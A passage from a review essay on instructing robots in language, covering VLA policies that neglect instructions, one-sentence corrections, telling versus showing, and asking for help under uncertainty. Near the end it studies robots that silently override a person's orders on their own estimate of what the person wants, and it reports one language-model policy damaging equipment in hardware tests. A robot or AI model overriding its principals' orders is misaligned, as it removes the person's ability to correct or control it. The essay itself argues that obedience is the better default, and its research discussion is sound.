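| Success with constant advice | 37.8% | 50.8% |

The first two rows show a big improvement, since chance is about 50%. This is good evidence that the neglect comes at least partly from the training data. The new training also nearly eliminated the damage done by constant advice, but it didn't make advice useful. Corrections still rescued slightly fewer episodes than retries, and only one of the five models did significantly better with corrections than with inverted ones.

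A movement in the right direction can easily fall short or overshoot, and the corrections rarely help with that. Park and colleagues suggest another reason: success in these tasks depends so much on the scene and on luck that it's a poor measure of whether the robot followed the instruction. They point to earlier work in which policies often completed SIMPLER tasks without any instruction. That is hard to reconcile with the near-zero success that Lian and colleagues report in the same simulator, although their model had never been trained with instructions.

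### Tasks that need the instruction

Park and colleagues built SIMPLER-IN to get a clearer measure, using tasks in which the camera image doesn't contain the information the robot needs. In the Path task, transparent panels block one side of a carrot, and the instruction says which side is open. In the Grasp task, the robot must pick up the carrot by its green or orange end, and in the Place task, it must put a spoon on the near or far part of a towel. Each model had 24 attempts per task, 12 with each version of the instruction.

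On the Path task, no model took the instructed path. The models trained on segment instructions got the carrot onto the plate in 20.8% of attempts, but the gripper passed over a panel every time. In their successful attempts at the other tasks, they grasped the requested end 35.3% of the time and used the requested part of the towel 44.4% of the time, both below the 50% expected from a policy that ignored the words.

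The Path task is very demanding because the robot has to detour around something it can't see and go back the same way. Real glass is usually a bit visible, so we can infer little from a failure about how a robot would respond to "go round the laptop". The Grasp result is more worrying because both ends of the carrot are in plain view and the robot only has to choose one.

The new training text likely explains this. About 84% of its segment instructions contain a direction word, but few mention parts of objects or sides of approach. The models probably learned to respond to "left" and "down" because those words went with different movements in training, without learning more generally that instructions can specify how to do something. If so, each kind of manner instruction needs its own training examples.

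### What happens inside the network

When a policy doesn't follow a request, it may have failed to encode the request, or the encoded request may not have affected its movement. Jiang and colleagues recovered the name of the requested object from the activations inside $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, and concluded that the failure occurs between encoding the request and producing the movement.

The classifier's result shows little more than that the network doesn't lose the object's name straight away. The classifier read the activity at the positions of the instruction's own words, where a trace of the name would survive even if the rest of the network never used it.

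Other measurements show where the instruction loses its influence. In one example, the instruction was changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up. Jiang and colleagues also found that $\pi_{0.5}$'s internal activity for different instructions grouped mainly by object before training on LIBERO, but mainly by scene in the middle layers afterwards. This fits the shortcut well, because training on scenes with one task each rewards the network for recognising the scene.

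They also used attention to estimate how much the instruction contributes to the action. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction's share was about 26% to 28% on LIBERO, 10% on the real robot and under 2% on another simulated benchmark. An instruction has a few dozen tokens and the images have hundreds, so a quarter is a large share per token, although they call it weak. Park and colleagues found no clear link between how much attention a model gave to words and how closely it followed them. Corrections received 41% to 103% as much attention per token as the task instruction, and even the models at the upper end didn't clearly benefit from the corrections.

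Attention only indicates where information might flow. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, intervened directly, with a method called activation patching:

1. Run the network with the right instruction and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on the same image with an altered instruction.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activity of one layer with the saved version, and measure how much the error in the predicted action changes.

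A large change means that the layer carries information from the words and that this information affects the movement. Because the full method takes so many runs, the paper also uses a faster approximation. Both models reacted strongly to a missing instruction and especially to swapped directions, such as "left" for "right". Naming an object that isn't in the scene had much less effect, and for GR00T N1.7 it mattered about as little as using a synonym. The approximation was reliable for GR00T N1.7, where its correlation with the full method was 0.95, but not for $\pi_{0.5}$, where it was 0.09.

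Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they measured whether the words changed the action, not whether they changed it correctly. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that ordinary VLAs follow a stated direction only about half the time. In LIBERO, "left" usually identifies an object, as in "the left plate", so swapping it may just make the label harder to recognise.

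Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested in *LA4VLA* whether a robot policy follows the words or the image when the two conflict. They trained a policy on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target", then kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. The policy moved in the stated direction in 98% of cases with the matching image and 63% with no image. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, it did so in only 35%, usually following the image instead.

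This policy had a separate instruction for each movement, as Park and colleagues recommend, and still relied on the image. A gripper high above a cup is nearly always about to go down, so a policy can predict a short instruction from the scene almost as well as a long one. Finer instructions make language more useful in training, but a policy can still rely on the image unless the same image also appears with different movements.

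### Remedies and their effects

The most direct remedy is to collect such data. One way is to add counterfactual labels, which are instructions and actions for other things the robot could have done in the same scene. A project called CAST has done this for robot navigation. Results on the Goal suite suggest that the remedy can work. Training there pairs one scene with ten tasks, and the policies do depend on the instruction, but they also depend on its exact wording and fail when it is in another language.

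LangForce changes the training objective instead. It trains the policy with and without access to the instruction, and adds a term based on

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid v, \ell)}{p(a \mid v)}$$

This quantity is large when an action makes sense only in light of the instruction, and zero when the image alone would have led to it. LangForce raised average success in SIMPLER from 55.2% to 66.5% without new data. But it is one of the two instruction-following models that Park and colleagues tested. Corrections rescued 6.0% of its failures, compared with 9.5% for retries, and constant advice lowered its success from 73.6% to 56.9%. Getting a policy to pick the right task doesn't seem to help it follow advice about how to do the task.

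Fang and colleagues leave the trained policy alone and exaggerate the effect of the instruction while the robot is working:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Here $a_{\text{without}}$ is the action predicted from the image alone and $a_{\text{with}}$ is the action predicted with the instruction. Suppose the usual object is on the left and the requested one is on the right. From the image alone, the policy predicts a move of 10 millimetres left, and adding the instruction reduces this to 6. With $\omega = 1$ the arm still goes 6 millimetres left, but with $\omega = 3$ it goes 2 millimetres right. If the instruction doesn't change the prediction, changing $\omega$ has no effect, and if the instruction shifts the prediction the wrong way, a larger $\omega$ increases the error.

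On LIBERO-CF, this raised the rate at which $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the requested task from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% with a separately trained image-only model. The robot still did the old task more often than the requested one. On real robots, success rose by 17.2 percentage points on average.

Lin and colleagues withheld images for part of training. They cut existing recordings into 33,000 short movements, described each in words, and trained a policy to predict the movement from the words and the robot's own position. Combined with ordinary training data, this raised success on real tasks to 83.3%, 45 points above the same model with no pretraining. On LIBERO the gain was 3.4 points. Training on words and movements alone also did better than an equivalent amount of ordinary pretraining, so the benefit doesn't come only from having more data. However, success rates can improve without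 the policy's actions depending more on the instructions.

To handle instructions in other languages, Dong and colleagues store the network's internal activity from English runs. When an instruction is in Thai, for example, they shift the network's activity towards the closest stored examples. For $\pi_{0.5}$, average success in the nine languages rose from 55–61% to 80–82%. They emphasise applying the shift only at steps where language matters most, but applying it at every step did almost as well. Simply training on translated instructions also raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in Chinese from 51.7% to 86.8% overall, and from 9.8% to 76.4% on the Goal suite.

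Someone who can't retrain the policy can still search for wording that works, and *Rephrase Before You Act* found that a single edit can change success a lot. But in experiments by Park and colleagues, adding a neutral sentence with no information about the task rescued 35.7% of failures for one model, InternVLA-M1, while a plain retry rescued 26.1%. A search over wordings could therefore find many "improvements" that are just lucky changes to the input. One way to check is to test the winning wording on new scenes, and then test whether its opposite makes the robot do the opposite.

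### Robots that do follow commands

Layered systems such as the bag-packing robot and RT-H respond to spoken corrections, which shows that nothing about VLAs prevents words from controlling movement. This is compatible with the findings above.

But both robots had learned those commands from recordings in which the words and the movements changed together. Park and colleagues describe the lower layer in such systems as an executor of predefined commands, and their own retrained models behave similarly, following "left" but not "by the green end". A language model in the upper layer can translate a freely worded request into a known command, which makes the system seem more general than it is. If someone asks the robot to carry the cup by its handle and no command for handles exists, the upper layer can interpret the request correctly but cannot convey it to the lower layer.

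## What language conveys well and what it conveys badly

An instruction can fail because no reasonable number of words would convey what the speaker wants, because the speaker doesn't know the right words, or because the robot's grounding step can't represent a correct instruction. For example, a robot with no command for handles can't carry a cup by its handle on request, even though the request is clear and easy to phrase, so this failure doesn't show that language is a poor way to describe movement.

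Imagining a helpful stranger in the robot's place is a rough way to tell whether a failure comes from the robot, the speaker or language itself. If the stranger could follow the instruction, the words were adequate and the robot is at fault. If the stranger couldn't follow it either, but the speaker could take over and do the task properly, the speaker knows something they haven't put into words. Language itself is the limit only if nobody could have expressed that knowledge in a practical number of words.

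### What one sentence can fix

Kwon and colleagues provide the best test case because they sorted a robot's failures before trying to correct any. They ran two frozen VLAs on 90 simulated tasks whose instructions were new to the models. One annotator then labelled every instruction that had led to at least one failure, 73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for $\pi_{0.5}$:

| Kind of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
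|---|---|---|---|
| Misread task | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Wrong object | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Wrong amount of movement | Reaches the right object but grasps too shallowly | 23% | 22% |
| Abandoned plan | Completes the first step and drops the second | 5% | 7% |

Their correction method deals only with wrong amounts. A person watches a failed rollout and writes something like "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts this into an axis (vertical), a direction (down), a size ("more") and a time window (from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds). The system then adds a push to whatever the policy does:

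$$a_t^{\text{corrected}} = a_t + w\,\phi(t)$$

$a_t$ is the policy's own action along that axis, and $w$ is the size of the push as a fraction of the largest step the controller allows. The curve $\phi(t)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the window. "Slightly" means a $w$ between 0.3 and 0.5, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" means 0.8 to 1.0, with a minus sign for down. Outside the window the policy acts alone, so the push only has to bring the arm to a position from which the policy can finish the task. In one task, the arm had to put a bowl in a drawer but stayed stuck until the episode timed out after 13.3 seconds. Half a second of extra downward movement at the start was enough to free it.

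In simulation, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on training tasks and 33 of 328 on new tasks. The second figure is low mainly because only 64 of the 328 failures came from the kind of faulty instruction the method addresses.

The results on a real arm are more impressive. Kwon and colleagues moved the robot's base, which made it miss its grasps, and wrote one sentence for each failing run of ten trials. Success at picking up and placing a familiar object rose from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, it rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Two longer tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes, stayed at 0 out of 30 because the policy never got past the first step and no correction could supply the rest of the plan.

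The authors wrote all the corrections themselves and did not compare them with simply trying again, which rescued 28% of failures in the tests by Park and colleagues. So some of the 65 recoveries could be luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the real arm's recoveries, because the arm had failed almost every trial in the runs that needed a correction. In simulation, GPT-5 mini wrote corrections of the same form, and they rescued no failures in up to ten attempts. This suggests that chance rarely rescued these failures, unless the model's corrections made recovery less likely.

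Corrections can do harm. When Kwon and colleagues replayed one correction on all 50 episodes of a microwave task, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successes fail, so the success rate fell from 82% to 76%. The simulated results above don't include this kind of harm, because the corrections ran only on episodes that had already failed. A fixed push makes sense when the robot makes nearly the same mistake every time, as it did after the move.

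This method can correct amounts but not targets, even though people name targets clearly and are vague about amounts. More than 70% of the failing instructions needed a different target or a better plan. A phrase like "the other bowl" is clear to a person, but the method can't use it because it can only turn language into a push along an axis, and no such push can specify a different bowl.

The words also convey less about amounts than they first seem to. The person only chooses between "slightly", "more" and "much", and the researchers had already set those ranges through trial runs in simulation. The person picks the time window by watching a video, and one of the corrections covers 2.6 to 2.8 seconds, which is more precise than anyone would be in ordinary speech. A panel with a few sliders and a timeline could convey the same information, but Kwon and colleagues didn't test one. They conclude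 that the value lies in the person's sense of size and timing rather than in language. That seems right, although they tested only one small model with a simple prompt, and its failure is weak evidence that other models lack the same sense.

### Telling and showing

People teaching other people avoid most of the grounding problem, so their results say more about language itself. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, used a game much like the shape game described earlier. After each round, some teachers typed a message and others replayed the level while the learner watched. Some teachers in each group saw the same shapes and colours as the learner, and the rest saw only how many points each object was worth. These are the average final scores of 164 pairs:

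| | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only points |
|---|---|---|
| Telling | 100 | 59 |
| Showing | 98 | 105 |

Learners whose teacher couldn't see what they saw averaged 59, the same as people who played with no teacher, so what the teacher told them brought no gain on average. These teachers made remarks like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help once the objects had moved. Words for shapes and colours made up 24% of the vocabulary of teachers with the full view and 2% of the other teachers' vocabulary.

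Demonstrations still worked because the teacher didn't have to know anything about the learner. Most teachers played as well as they could and left the learner to work out the reasons for their moves. But demonstrations taught less precisely than language. Learners who watched one learned that circles were good in general, and only those whose teacher could name the colours learned which colour of circle was worth the most.

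In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) then varied the complexity of the rule that decided whether an object gained or lost a point. Each object was pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. The simplest rules depended on one feature; for example, all blue objects might gain a point. Under a harder rule, only solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes might gain one. After ten rounds, 208 learners gave the value of each of the eight kinds of object. Learners who had received messages did better overall, and their lead over those who had watched demonstrations grew as the rule became more complex. Those who had watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though this effect was weak. In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, hiding the features from the teacher again made messages less effective, but not demonstrations.

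*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern among artificial agents that developed their own ways of teaching. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones.

A person talking to a robot is often in the position of the teacher who sees only points. They know which outcomes they like, but not which features the robot uses to represent the kitchen. This is a reason to demonstrate a task rather than describe it, but demonstrations help only if the robot can detect what matters. The learner in these games could see everything that mattered, but a robot may not. When it lacks the relevant feature, as the cup-carrying arm lacked one for distance from the person's body, demonstrations and verbal instructions both fail.

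Demonstrations also need interpretation. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to cross a grid of coloured tiles, either just to do the task or to show someone else how it worked. Those showing the task made an average of 1.38 return visits to places they had already been, compared with 0.10 for those just doing it. The detours gave the watcher more information about which tiles were safe, but a robot that copied the path literally would learn them as part of the task. People don't always teach this way. In the second experiment of the 2023 study, 75% of demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score.

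### Positions, forces and moments

Words can specify a position exactly, as in "31 centimetres from the laptop", but few people can judge that distance by eye. Pointing to the spot with a finger or a mouse is easy. In *ImageInThat*, Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues (2025) had ten people instruct a robot in simulated kitchens by typing or by dragging objects in a picture of the room. People took 64.8% less time to create instructions with the pictures and were more confident that a robot would understand them.

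This is the most direct comparison between words and another way of giving instructions, and the picture interface did far better. But it measured how quickly people could write instructions, not how well a robot carried them out. The picture interface also suggested likely next steps, captioned every change and accepted typed requests, so those features may account for some of the time saved.

Drawing can convey paths as well as places. In *Robotic Visual Instruction* (2025), a person draws on the camera image. The tail of an arrow marks where to grasp an object, the shaft gives the path and the head marks the destination. A circle with an arrow means rotation, and the colour gives the order of the steps. One curved stroke round a laptop specifies a series of points that would take a paragraph to describe, but a stroke on a flat image doesn't by itself give a height above the table. *L2D2*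 (2025) reports that people taught a robot faster and more successfully with its drawing method than with two earlier ones, but it didn't compare drawing with speech.

Guiding the arm by hand gives the most detail. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), people who tried hand guidance, a joystick and gestures said hand guidance could express every movement the robot could make. The joystick was awkward for precise angles. Gestures felt more natural for some final adjustments, but grounding can limit them as it does sentences. The system sometimes lost track of the hand and offered no way to control some rotations.

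In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey use different kinds of physical and visual feedback for different purposes. A demonstration outlines the task, a push on the arm refines one part of the movement, and a ranking identifies the robot's best attempt. Their method learns a reward by assuming that whatever the person did is better than slightly altered versions of it. A single push therefore provides a lot of information, because the method treats the corrected path as better than many alternatives.

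Neither study included spoken corrections. The OLAF and RT-H experiments did compare words with steering, but reached opposite results.

Force is harder to put into words than position because people don't know how many newtons they are using. They can name an event instead, as when a person told ARCHITECT's robot to lower a pasta box until it touched the shelf. That works because contact with a shelf is easy to detect. There is no such event to name when a knife reaches the right depth in apple skin, so the peeling robot described earlier learned from recordings that included the forces on the knife.

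Events also make timing easy to describe. "Let go once it's upright" doesn't require a clock. But if nothing visible marks the right moment, live speech is too slow. The microwave correction lasted a fifth of a second, while Liu and colleagues allowed a second or two just for a person to notice a mistake and press stop. A spoken correction can still get the timing right on the next attempt if the person can watch a recording and read off the time.

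The misread tasks in the taxonomy show a different problem, which is that the speaker and the robot can use different frames of reference. "The middle bowl" is precise once they agree on whether it means the middle of the row or the middle of the picture. A longer phrase might fix this, but the speaker would have to realise that the robot was using the picture, and most people wouldn't. Pointing at the bowl avoids the ambiguity. Shi and colleagues suggest that pointing and other gestures would usefully supplement spoken corrections, though the bag-packing robot can't interpret them.

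Omitted details can be a worse problem than relative descriptions. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) had people watch robot tasks and write the instruction they would give another person. As the tasks grew, people compressed their instructions more, relying on the scene and leaving out steps. Xu and Wu measure how much of a task an instruction covers by checking whether it specifies the action, object and destination of each movement. "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" gives the action and object for two movements but neither destination, so it supplies four of six items. "The bin on the left" counts as a destination, though the robot has to find it.

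In tests on up to 120 simulated tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ did fairly well when it had to work out from the scene what a description referred to. It did much worse when it had to infer what to do or divide a request into steps. Even when the instructions included every step, it did better if given them one at a time than all at once. People could easily state the missing steps, but they leave them out because another person wouldn't need them.

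Both the speaker's limits and the limits of language affect the teaching of practical skills. Sumers and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that teachers of music, dance, cooking and sport rely heavily on demonstration, despite having large specialist vocabularies. The paper's results on shapes and colours might not hold for such skills.

*Don't Yell at Your Robot* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) proposes correcting a robot's movements by hand and recording the corrections in language. A language model chooses the robot's movement, and a person pushes the arm if it goes wrong. The software then estimates the movement the person intended and adds a description of it to the model's next prompt, so the person doesn't have to put the correction into words. This is only a proof of concept so far, and the description presumably loses some of the detail in the push.

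### Rules for things that aren't there

Language can describe things that aren't present, while demonstrations, drawings and pushes all need something to act on. In the mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues point out that a speaker can describe a rare or dangerous case that the listener has never met, such as a poisonous mushroom. Someone watching a guide who never picks poisonous mushrooms can't tell whether they are deadly, unpleasant or just absent from that patch. Similarly, an instruction can mention a laptop that isn't on the table today.

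Prohibitions are hard to demonstrate even when the object is present, because any path that avoids the laptop also avoids most of the room. In the 2020 game, teachers could have collected a bad object on purpose as a warning, since their own score didn't count. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths looked at the demonstrations that scored below the maximum and found no clear strategy of this kind. A learner would also have had to realise that the teacher was giving a warning and not advice. Saying "Squares are bad" states the prohibition directly, so the learner doesn't have to infer it from the teacher's actions.

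*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (FLEX) gives some evidence that a robot can use prohibitions from ordinary people. It combines corrections typed by its user-study participants with expert demonstrations on a physical arm. FLEX kept performing well over a series of corrections, while simpler methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

Reasons are the clearest example of information that language can add to behaviour. In ReCouPLe, for example, the preference labels could be explained by either size or colour, and reasons were needed to determine which one mattered.

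Language also seems to convey exceptions well, judging by the two-feature rules in the 2023 game. Saying "Solid shapes are good, unless they're blue" takes a few seconds. A learner watching someone collect solid pink shapes and leave solid blue ones has to infer the rule, and may conclude only that "pink is good".

Language conveys priorities only in part. It is easy to say that avoiding spills matters more than speed, but comparisons between rollouts are better for estimating how much more. Speakers also tend to mention only their top priority. In the 2020 game, many teachers named the most valuable objects straight away but mentioned that triangles were worthless much later or not at all.

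### A language model as the policy

A language model that controls the robot directly might do better than VLAs if the trouble with VLAs is that they don't understand enough of what people say. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. At each turn, the model receives three camera images and the position of both grippers, and replies with the coordinates a gripper should move to. Ordinary software works out the joint movements. The model had no robot training for this test.

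Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, ahead of all 40 publicly listed robot policies. The best of those, DM0.5, averaged 19.34%. The success rates by type of task differ far more than the averages:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, or specified by language or images | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Generalisation | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% |
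| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |

Given instructions on how to stack a set of blocks, Astra succeeded 40% of the time, and no public policy succeeded more than 2.7% of the time. Astra never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, while the best policy did so 59.3% of the time. Astra often seemed to have the right plan but then lifted to the wrong height, approached at the wrong angle or corrected too late. A single sentence could repair these faults in the frozen VLAs.

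The language models' overall lead is less certain than the pattern, because they received a written description of each task and its scoring and the public policies didn't. The result also doesn't extend to language models in general, since GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88% through the same interface. Anthropic has tested language models at several levels of control, from setting motor torques to giving instructions to a pretrained policy. Zhang and colleagues report that the rate of complete success in Anthropic's tests on LIBERO tasks never exceeded 5.5%.

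Demonstrations didn't help Astra, and it did worst when the demonstration was described in text. On 340 matched trials, it succeeded 22.9% of the time with no example, 17.9% with images and gripper positions from one demonstration, and 12.9% with a text description of one. Each demonstration came from a different arrangement of the objects, so Astra may have copied positions that no longer applied. An example may also add little when the model already understands the task.

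A model that received measured distances might write much better corrections than GPT-5 mini did from video alone. Astra had some success correcting itself when the software reported how far each movement had missed. With random errors averaging 10 centimetres added to every movement, it still picked up the object in three of eight trials. Kwon and colleagues cite this evaluation as a reason to doubt that a stronger model would write better corrections, but controlling an arm differs from estimating the size of a miss from a recording.

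Astra is still not safe to use on a real robot arm. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests after its actions were repeatedly unsafe and damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

### Which signal for which content

Only some of the evidence comes from comparing language with another signal on the same task. The claims about force, exact paths and dangers that aren't present rest on argument or on systems that were never tested with the alternative signal.

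| What the person wants to convey | Best signal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A rule with several features or an exception | Words, if teacher and learner share the features | Sumers and colleagues found that telling's lead over showing grew with complexity |
| A rule, when the teacher can't see the learner's features | Demonstration | Pairs tested by Sumers and colleagues scored 105 with showing and 59 with telling |
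| A danger that isn't present | Words | Sumers and colleagues give the argument, without a test against showing |
| A prohibition | Words for what to avoid, demonstrations for how much it matters | FLEX kept working over a series of real users' corrections; no test of words alone |
| A reason for a choice | Preference label plus words | ReCouPLe reached 71% against 17% for labels alone, with simulated reasons |
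| A priority | Words for the order, comparisons for the exchange rate | Learners in the 2020 game learned the top-valued objects best from words; no direct test on exchange rates |
| Which object goes where | Moving objects in a picture | Mahadevan and colleagues measured 64.8% less time than typing, with ten people |
| The direction and rough size of a repeated miss | A sentence with a time window | Kwon and colleagues raised success from 10 to 30 out of 30 twice; no test against sliders |
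| A familiar movement at a different moment | Words | RT-H reached about 63% after phrase corrections; RT-2 reached 13% after steering |
| A movement the policy can't yet make | Taking over the controls | Takeovers averaged 87.4% in the OLAF simulations, and words 63.8% |
| An exact path | Drawing or guiding by hand | People in *How Should We Teach Robots?* said hand guidance could express every movement; no test against words |
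| Force | Demonstration with force recording | The peeling robot learned this way; no test against words |
| Quality that people recognise but can't describe | Preference label | The peeling robot improved its cuts this way; no test against words |

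## Ambiguous, false and disobeyed instructions

A person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Even a robot that understands and obeys every word can't tell which bowl the person means. If it guesses and picks the metal one, it could start a fire, but few people would put up with a robot that asks about everything.

### Deciding when to ask

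The two bowls come from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Their system, KnowNo, lets the user choose an acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$ and tries to ask no more often than that rate requires. It uses a statistical method called conformal prediction:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
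2. The model picks a letter. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that step.
3. Before anyone uses the robot, engineers collect $N$ example scenarios and label the correct step in each. For each scenario they record $\kappa = 1 - (\text{confidence in the correct step})$, which is high when the model had little faith in the right answer.
4. They sort these scores and find $\hat{q}$, the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.
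5. In a new scene, the robot keeps every step in which the model's confidence is at least $1 - \hat{q}$. If only one step remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

With 400 scenarios and a failure rate of 15%, $\hat{q}$ is the 341st score. Suppose that score is 0.8. The robot then keeps any step with at least 20% confidence. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 30%, the robot keeps both and asks. If it gives them 85% and 10%, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

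The method guarantees that

$$P(\text{the correct step is among those kept}) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

If the new scene comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions. The chance that it falls within the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. This proof doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. With a worse model, the system keeps more options and asks for help more often. In a kitchen test, KnowNo met the target with both Google's PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5, but it asked for help 67% of the time with PaLM-2L and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E.

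On a real robot in that kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct step in 87% of trials, against 62% for a robot that never asked for help. The robot using KnowNo completed the task in only 76% of trials, because the guarantee covers the choice of step, not whether the arm can carry it out. With a simpler rule based on the model's raw confidence, the robot chose equally well but asked for help 81% of the time.

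A robot that sorted food by a person's partly hidden preferences, with a target of 75%, asked at least one question in 92% of trials. Many of the questions were unavoidable because the robot couldn't have known the preferences, but some people would rather sort the food themselves than answer so many questions.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that may easily not hold in a home. The new scenes must resemble the examples, the text must describe the objects correctly, and the person must answer truthfully. The guarantee is also an average over all scenes, so a robot could meet a target of 85% while failing in every scene with a metal bowl, provided such scenes are rare. The method counts all failures equally, whether the robot starts a fire or puts a block on the wrong side of a bowl.

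*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a Google DeepMind benchmark that measures whether a robot's planning model can predict if a task is possible and ask for human help when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores.

### Checking a correction

*Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats a correction as a claim that could be false, whereas KnowNo assumes its human helper is always right. The agent does household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation. Early in each task, a simulated user tells it where an object is, for example that the saltshaker is at cabinet 2. Each true claim is paired with a false one that differs only in the location.

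The agent can accept the claim, reject it, look for itself or ask the speaker. If $\pi$ is the probability that the claim is true and $C$ is the cost of a mistake, the expected costs are

$$\text{accept: } (1-\pi)\,C \qquad \text{reject: } \pi\, C \qquad \text{look: the cost of looking}$$

The expected loss from asking is the loss assigned to the question plus the expected loss from a wrong or missing answer. The agent picks the option with the lowest expected loss. In the saltshaker example, $\pi$ is 0.5 and a mistake has a loss of 1, so accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 0.5. The loss is 0.25 for a question and 0.10 for looking, so the agent looks. It opens the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

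Across 972 corrections, this agent judged every claim correctly. It could do so because opening a cabinet in ALFWorld gives a complete list of its contents, so looking always shows whether a claim is true. An agent that looked every time did equally well. Always accepting or always rejecting was right half the time because half the claims were false.

To test how much looking the agent could avoid, Cheng and colleagues gave it counts of where objects usually were in the training tasks. In the main runs, they treated a mistake as equivalent to six actions. If looking takes one action and asking is treated as more than one, the agent should look unless it is at least five-sixths sure that the claim is true or false. Compared with always looking, using the counts saved an average of 0.56 actions' worth of effort per scenario over 340 scenarios, and 0.66 in a second set of 308. The agent made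 four mistakes in each set, while an agent that relied on the counts alone made 32 in the second set.

It is unclear whether looking is better than asking. An agent with the same counts that could ask but not look had slightly higher total costs, but the difference could be due to chance. Both agents also received figures for the speaker's reliability, which a real robot would have to learn.

This is a sensible way to handle corrections, but the study is an easy test of it. No people took part, and every method completed every task, so at worst a false correction wasted effort. The counts also make the agent doubt people who keep things in unusual places, such as salt in the fridge, though their corrections are the most useful because the agent would never have looked there first.

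The method works only for claims the robot can check. It can open a cabinet to look for a saltshaker, but it has only the person's orders and behaviour to judge whether they really want the cup to pass over the laptop.

### Whether to obey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and then does whatever is best on that estimate. The person knows their own preferences but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot's gain from using its own judgement is

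$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})]$$

where $R$ is the reward according to the person's true preferences. An obedient robot always has $\Delta = 0$, so any gain requires some disobedience. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best estimating robot never does worse on average than the obedient one. It does better unless the person's orders are perfect.

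Random mistakes average out over many instructions. Suppose a person always wants a robot to carry coffee round a laptop, but says "straight across" by mistake one time in five. A robot that always obeys will carry the coffee over the keyboard on a fifth of its trips. Another robot has received the instruction "round" eight times and "across" twice. If it is given the error rate and starts by treating both preferences as equally likely, the odds are now 4,096 to 1 that the person wants "round". It can then treat "across" as a mistake and go round every time.

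But perhaps the person said "across" on the two days when a toddler was standing on the other side of the table. If the robot has no feature for toddlers, it will treat a correct order as a mistake and carry hot coffee towards the child. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features disobeyed less than they should have but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

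Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its features are incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, estimates the preferences that would best explain that order alone. With the right features, the ordered action should nearly always be the best one under that estimate. If it often isn't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this helped when features were missing and did no long-run harm when they weren't. The test resembles the confidence measure in the cup-carrying robot that couldn't represent distance from a person's body.

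A robot has the strongest reason to disobey when an order is plainly a slip. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. But a robot in a home will almost always fail to account for something people care about, and an order may be its only sign of the omission. Obedience is therefore the better default for now. Milli and colleagues also conclude this, although they hope that robots will eventually decide for themselves when to obey.

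In their model the robot can't speak, so it has to obey or silently do something else. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a benchmark in which the robot can reply. When a supervisor orders it to lift a crate above its rated capacity, it can explain why it won't, or offer to fetch a dolly. An open refusal is much safer than a silent one because it lets the supervisor supply whatever the robot didn't know.

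### Reading too much into a lesson

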